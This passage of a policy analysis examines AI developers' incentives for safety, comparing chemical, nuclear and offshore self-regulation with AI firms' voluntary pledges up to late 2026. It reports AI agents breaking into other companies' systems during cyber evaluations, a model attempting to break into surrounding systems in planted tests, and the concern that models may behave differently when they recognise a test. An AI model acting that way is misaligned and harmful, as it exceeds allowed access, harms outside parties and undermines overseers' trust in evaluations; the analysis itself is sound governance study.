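The claim that developers are racing is better supported. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its latest annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a large part of a huge market. Its leaders and their rivals also describe the technology as decisive for humanity's future. Trout argues that this race rewards developers for fixing faults that put customers off, such as invented facts, but not for preventing a disaster that is unlikely anyway.

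Trout cites several signs of neglect. Developers have reportedly rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and OpenAI disbanded a team working on controlling superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected. This evidence is indirect, because researchers' opinions about priorities do not show how much a particular developer ought to spend, and developers could rush tests because of optimism or short horizons as easily as because of the race.

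### Don't valuable firms have more to lose?

One reply is that a firm with large assets and good prospects will be careful to protect them. The simplest theory of judgment-proofness counts only a firm's current assets, but Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners who go bankrupt also lose their future profits. The hypothetical firm's $100 billion already includes those profits. If only $10 billion of it were current assets, counting those alone would value the precaution at $5 million a year instead of $50 million.

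The reply is more persuasive for larger firms. A firm worth $400 billion would value the precaution at $200 million a year and break even by taking it. One worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was at its last private valuation, would value it at about $480 million, nearly what the precaution is worth to society. If a company that valuable understood the risk and expected a disaster to wipe out its entire value, it would have reason to take almost every worthwhile precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would again have less than a tenth of the incentive it should. A large company can also protect much of its wealth from victims' claims by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

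More importantly, a firm can also lose its future profits by falling behind competitors. The precaution lowers the chance of ruin by 0.05 percentage points a year. If it also delayed the firm's products enough to raise the chance of commercial failure by 0.1 points, it would make the firm less likely to survive. This is true however valuable the firm is, because it would lose the same future profits either way.

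Evans and Gilpatric find that firms may take more care than is efficient when their main fear is liability, but take less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict when their main fear is poor profits. Trout puts many AI start-ups in the second group, since they run at large losses and depend on investors who expect fast growth. Trout also cites studies of other industries in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, although a shortage of money could also explain that. The reply therefore works best for a profitable company with a secure lead, and poorly for one that expects to fail if it slows down.

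### Can a weak safety rule make things worse?

If firms do too little on their own, a legislature might start with a modest minimum standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can lower safety if it applies to the wrong company.

In their model, a general developer builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the specialist can add more safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so two moderate efforts are cheaper than one large one. Customers pay more for a safer product.

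Take the simplest version, in which revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19:

profit = half the revenue − (safety added)² = 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875

Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can choose to add no safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist does so because its half of the revenue (0.245) just covers its cost (0.240). The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

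The fall in safety can be much larger than that. With the same numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 brings safety down to the legal minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety however the two companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

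Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to make this deal without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep it. The law makes the deal binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The backfiring result depends on the developer already investing in safety because customers will pay for it. Customers pay little to protect strangers from a catastrophe, so there may be little voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace. The result is therefore more of a concern for everyday faults than for tail risks. It also concerns rules that apply only to specialists, whereas SB 53 and the similar state laws apply to general developers.

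## What happened when hazardous industries policed themselves?

A disaster at one company can damage every company in its industry, so they all have a reason to set up a joint body with power over them. The American chemical, nuclear and offshore oil industries all set up joint safety programmes after disasters. Researchers have measured the results far better for chemicals than for the other two.

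### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In the late 1980s the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

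Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set no targets. The pollution code required each firm to keep reducing its waste without saying by how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

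King and Lenox tested two predictions. The first was that members would improve faster than other firms, because they would learn from each other and embarrass the laggards. The second was that members would improve more slowly, because a member accused of negligence could reply that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders would find it harder to tell careful members from careless ones.

The test used the Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996, with 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox compared them in four steps:

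1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of a given size.
3. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores for each firm.
4. They compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

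Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main comparison, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The second test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped and tentative evidence that it did harm.

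The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The improvement sped up after 1990, but almost all of the acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Someone looking only at the industry's total emissions could easily have credited the programme with the improvement.

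The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and type. Some may have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully, but a programme that accepts anyone will attract firms that want protection from criticism as well as firms that want to improve.

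Simply comparing members with non-members is unfair to the programme, since members may have done badly because of the kind of firm they were. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. They predicted whether each firm would join from facts that should not affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as characteristics of the firm's other plants. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of these cuts.

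### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

King and Lenox studied emissions rather than accidents like Bhopal, partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) pooled 14 years of records from 2,963 plants. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year.

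The larger estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran), show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only because the model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

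Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the early benefit, if it was real. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on liability and insurance, and managers can do much of it by paying more attention. Workers also help, since they are the ones who would get hurt. But cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may earn the firm nothing, especially if the law does not restrict the pollutant. On this account, the programme only got firms to do what was already in their interest.

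A precaution against catastrophe could belong to either group. Some precautions are cheap and protect the firm as well as its neighbours, while others, like the $200 million precaution that the hypothetical firm refuses, cost the firm more than it gains. The accident data also concern much smaller events than Bhopal. The sample contains 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A programme that prevents falls and small fires does not necessarily prevent a release of poison gas over a city.

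### What outside certification changed

Critics complained that nobody outside the industry could verify the members' reports. Li and colleagues report that the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organisation, telephoned 192 facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 111 responded, and only about 19 answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review by industry peers. When the group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

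The association then required every member to be certified by accredited outside auditors. Certification began in 2005, every member had to pass by the end of 2007, and certificates had to be renewed every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors certified management systems. A firm had to show that it had a process for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but it did not have to reach any particular level of emissions.

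*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

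Certification may have had an effect too small to detect in these results. It may also have had less left to do, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that an outside auditor will make up for a weak standard. An auditor can honestly confirm that a firm has a plan for chemical spills without finding out whether the plan would work.

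Chemical distributors adopted a stricter code. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in outside checks, and nine more for refusing on-site audits after 1998. Distributors accepted a stricter code because their business partners were demanding. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check the firms that handled their products, so a distributor with several suppliers faced a different audit from each, and a single respected audit was less trouble. A group of 18 chemical makers also pays for a tougher inspection that describes both how a distributor's workers unload trucks and the manual's instructions for doing so.

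Nash concludes that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. A chemical maker can drop a careless distributor and lose little, whereas a trade association that expels a careless member loses that member's fees. Nash adds that researchers still needed to find out whether the stricter code made distribution safer.

### Nuclear power: inspections with consequences

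The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. The companies that run the reactors pay for all its work. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first commander of the nuclear submarine Nautilus.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which usually includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches operators at work and looks for weaknesses in maintenance and training. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). It also circulates lessons from each plant to the rest of the industry, usually without naming the plant.

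The public never sees the scores, but the companies' chief executives hear one another's at an annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant scores poorly has to face people whose own businesses could close if that plant has an accident. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes to inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO scores plants fairly or whether a poor score leads to repairs.

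A poor score can also cost money. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets premiums. Because the policyholders own the insurer, they all help pay when one of them has an accident. (They also share liability to the public through a separate pool.)

INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO does not need to share its assessments often, as long as a stubborn company believes that it might.

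The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). King and Lenox report that he considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. In their summary, nuclear power had three advantages over the chemical industry: fewer companies, government regulation that reduced competition between them, and the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

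### How much does a clean record prove?

The plants' record did improve. Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from several a year in the early 1980s to less than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO's contribution is much harder to measure, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Responsible Care was easier to evaluate, partly because most chemical companies did not belong to it and could serve as a comparison group.

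No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make roughly 4,500 reactor-years, which is a far longer record than one firm could accumulate by itself. Even so, it can rule out only fairly high risks:

| True yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor | Chance of no meltdown in 4,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% |
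| 1 in 100,000 | 96% |

The clean record is strong evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 1,000. But a clean record would be the most likely result whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so it provides little evidence of whether INPO achieved even a tenfold reduction from one to the other.

Near misses are more frequent than meltdowns and can reveal problems even when there has been no meltdown. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the damage was developing and missed it. Neither this failure nor the decades without a meltdown is enough to show whether the inspections worked. The case for INPO is good, but it rests mostly on Rees's account of how it works and on the fall in smaller failures, so it is much less certain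 than the clean record suggests.

### Offshore drilling: a partial copy

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. Managers had visited the rig that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. But the rig's owner, Transocean, had surveyed its crews a few weeks earlier, and about 46% of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides.

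The presidential commission on the spill recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute. It gave INPO as the leading example, though it also discussed Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead describe Responsible Care as the model, and object that nobody had yet shown that it reduced accidents. The commission also warned against putting the institute under the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry.

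In 2011 the industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the American Petroleum Institute. The centre promotes outside audits of companies' safety systems and collects incident reports so that members can learn from them. These activities resemble parts of INPO's work, but the centre did not copy INPO's separation from lobbying or its system of scores, which are reported to chief executives and used by an insurer.

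The offshore oil industry was also less suited to the nuclear model. Oil companies compete for drilling sites and have technical secrets to protect, and responsibility for a well is spread across several businesses. At Deepwater Horizon, BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The firms did share some of the consequences of the spill, because the government suspended deepwater drilling by every company, but the suspension ended within six months.

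The government has since required offshore operators to have safety management systems and outside audits. If blowouts have become less likely, the centre may deserve some of the credit, but the new rules could explain the improvement equally well.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The industries differed in several ways that could explain the results:

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Offshore drilling | Frontier AI |
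|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster could ruin every firm | Shared loss of reputation | Plausible | Drilling stopped for months | Plausible but untested |
| Few firms | No, about 1,500 | Yes, a few dozen | No, many operators and contractors | Yes, a handful |
| Joint body can penalise members | Expulsion, which it never used | Poor scores, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Weakly | No |
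| Regulator can stop the activity | Yes, for breaches of the law | Yes | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Little direct competition | No | Yes | No | No |

Nuclear power met all five conditions, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered most. Chemical distributors, by contrast, were numerous and competed with each other, but their association still expelled members because the distributors' suppliers cared about the audits. Andrew King finds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation behind them, an impartial way to judge compliance, and forums where members can revise the rules.

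Penalties and reliable inspection are probably the most important conditions, since a firm that can cheat unnoticed or unpunished has little reason to comply. The other conditions help explain why an industry would accept inspection and penalties. Companies are more willing to accept a strict inspector if a competitor's accident could close them down, and if the inspection reveals nothing their competitors could use.

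Frontier AI meets the condition on numbers and may meet the one on shared ruin. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. But a developer might expect to gain from a rival's disaster if customers moved to its own models. The chemical industry shows that a shared bad reputation is not enough, since it led firms to join a programme together but not to accept penalties.

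The clearest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. An electric utility in Georgia lost no customers when it taught a utility in Illinois to run a reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn how a developer trains its models. A joint body would therefore probably need permanent inspectors who do not work for any developer, an agreement on which safety lessons developers must share, and permission under antitrust law to penalise a competitor.

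The developers founded a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share safety research and information, but it does not inspect or score its members. The state laws in California, Illinois and New York do not create a regulator that can shut down a developer, as the NRC can shut down a reactor. Congress could create one. American stockbrokers already police themselves under a federal regulator, so this arrangement can exist outside the nuclear industry.

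Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure, as the chemical makers did with distributors. But they would probably enforce only the precautions that protect their own business, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model.

An AI body could also learn even less from a clean record than INPO can, because a handful of developers accumulate years of experience far more slowly than 100 reactors do. The body would have to judge its members by near misses and direct inspection, and outsiders to the industry would have to be able to check those judgements.

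## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI developers have no joint inspector like INPO, but they have made safety promises to governments and published their own safety policies. The oldest date from 2023, long enough ago to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research the harm AI might do to society, and apply AI to problems such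 as climate change. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same subjects.

The White House created no way to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the checking themselves:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats.
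2. They collected what the 16 companies had published about their own conduct up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports.
3. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.
4. Each company's score was the percentage of indicators for which it had published enough evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

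The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models, so they met most of that commitment by default. The other half averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI, despite its high total, missed that indicator and the one on insider threats.

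A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models. A high score is also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Because all 30 indicators count equally, a company could score 90% without publishing anything about weight security. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also does not show whether any company changed its behaviour because of the commitments or was already doing what it promised.

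### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Keeping the promise could cost a company a great deal of money, so it might have distinguished careful developers from careless ones, but each company wrote its own framework and could rewrite it.

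Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did, but the February 2026 version dropped it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

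The policy now promises a delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
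- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. They may not apply even when all the rivals are careful, because Anthropic has to know that they are. If it had four careful competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

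The promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable." In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a rapid acceleration, which is reasonable, but the promises may take effect later as a result.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an initially negative reaction to the February rewrite but notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly abandoning a commitment is more honest than quietly breaking it later. Both points are fair, but outsiders who relied on the old promise no longer have it, and Anthropic dropped it before it had ever forced the company to stop while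 its rivals continued.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Those conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but one careless company could still lower the standard for others.

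### The latest scorecard

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using evidence collected up to 3 June. They gave no company more than a C+. Four of the nine (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had not published a full safety framework. The index found both progress and gaps at the other five:

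| Developer | Grade | Weakened or missing | Strengthened or in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause | Detailed framework, with a commitment to outside audits |
| OpenAI | C | Weakened its pause pledge; leaders can override the safety advisory group | Broad risk tests and strong outside testing |
| Google DeepMind | C | Weakened its pause pledge; unclear who besides top executives could stop a release | Framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company |
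| Meta | D+ | Weakened its pause pledge; no system for auditing the framework | More detail about threats; rewards for reporting flaws that could lead to catastrophe |
| xAI | F | No procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision | A fuller published framework |

The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and the grades depend on what its reviewers think companies ought to do. The finding about pause pledges depends less on judgement, since anyone can compare the old and new documents. It is also the most relevant to a tail risk, because a promise to stop is useful only when stopping is expensive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement.

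Anthropic has tightened other parts of its policy. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August as promised. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to order an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Without such an order, a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

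According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic also met one of its public goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as all the participants in its reward programme combined at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but it had said in advance how it would measure success.

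### Delays that cost something

Withholding a product is a stronger sign of commitment than publishing a report. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute lists Mythos among the systems that their developers considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

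Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. So the American government can sometimes stop a release even without a dedicated AI regulator, though in this case it used export-control rules and acted only after the model was public.

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can attack software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public products would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI had also not been monitoring every training and testing run in which models used tools. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

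These incidents resemble Trout's example of a model that commits cybercrimes while still in testing. A developer could protect its customers well and still endanger people who aren't its customers.

OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for its rivals:

1. It immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restarted them individually under stricter controls.
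2. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.
3. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in its framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.
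4. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
5. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

Astra was released only 27 days after the first warning about it, but the changes were still burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

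This delay is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can affect a valuable product. But it followed an embarrassing accident, so it doesn't show that the framework would work without one. OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra was safe enough. In tests with planted targets, OpenAI's previous model tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

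OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching the highest thresholds. Experience could justify stricter rules, but a company whose products are reaching its thresholds also has a reason to relax them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

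The accord is one page long and describes four layers of control:

1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
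3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process and receive the internal and external reports.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He added that the companies' survival was at stake if something went wrong, but the survival motive gives the hypothetical firm only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

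Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord adds an outside check on the company's controls and makes specific directors responsible for them. It also addresses the kind of break-in that happened that summer. But the company decides what the controls should do, and the auditor checks only whether they do it. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task, and researchers found that their certificates had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents. The accord's auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publishing the results. Anyone who repeated Wang and colleagues' study would therefore still depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

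Two months is too short to judge the accord, and the signatories' conduct since signing it has been mixed. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause goes further than the accord requires, and further than Anthropic's own policy promises if a careless rival is close behind. But it does not by itself stop training or internal testing, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests.

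### A first draft of the law, or a substitute for it?

Voluntary promises can lead to law. Companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible, and a statute then makes it compulsory for everyone. For example, the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then required large developers to have them. The accord's text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, also anticipates this path: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

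The Future of Life Institute observes that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some apparently voluntary improvements may therefore be preparation for the law.

Turning a promise into law can also leave part of it voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, while its older framework continues to cover practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Keeping the two separate makes sense, because a company that faced penalties for missing an ambitious goal would probably set an easier one. But the more ambitious promises remain in documents that the company can change.

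The less favourable reading is that promises reassure the public and so weaken the demand for law, as the models of pre-emption predict. The federal record is consistent with this. The 2023 signatories said they would follow their commitments until regulation replaced them, yet three years later the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and the government responded to the break-ins with another voluntary agreement. But Congress often fails to pass contested laws, so it might have done no more without the promises. State laws are evidence against a strong version of this reading, because California, Illinois and New York all legislated after the companies made their promises.

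Both readings can be true of different promises. Legislators can copy a published framework more easily than a vague promise to empower a safety team, but the vague promise may reassure the public just as well. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a specific goal, a description of the evidence that would count as meeting it, and a requirement that companies report what they did. These changes would also make a promise easier to turn into law.

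### What do the calls to slow down reveal?

By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company promised to pause first. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

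A company could sincerely ask for such an agreement, or for regulation, and still race until it gets one. In Han and colleagues' example, each of the two racing teams would welcome a rule that bound both, but would lose everything by being careful alone.

A company that only wanted to appear careful could make the same request. Suppose a joint pause would cost it $10 billion, and its endorsement would raise the chance of a pause from 2% to 2.1%. Endorsing the pause would then add only $10 million to its expected costs, a small price for the goodwill. A company's position on a bill with specific duties and penalties is better evidence of its intentions. The institute's reviewers found that public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation.

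The claim that no company can slow down alone also deserves some doubt, because it excuses the company making it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks on its own, and Anthropic has paused general releases without waiting for an international agreement. Evidently these companies can withstand a short delay. Their argument is stronger for a pause of a year or more, which could make them lose their place at the frontier.

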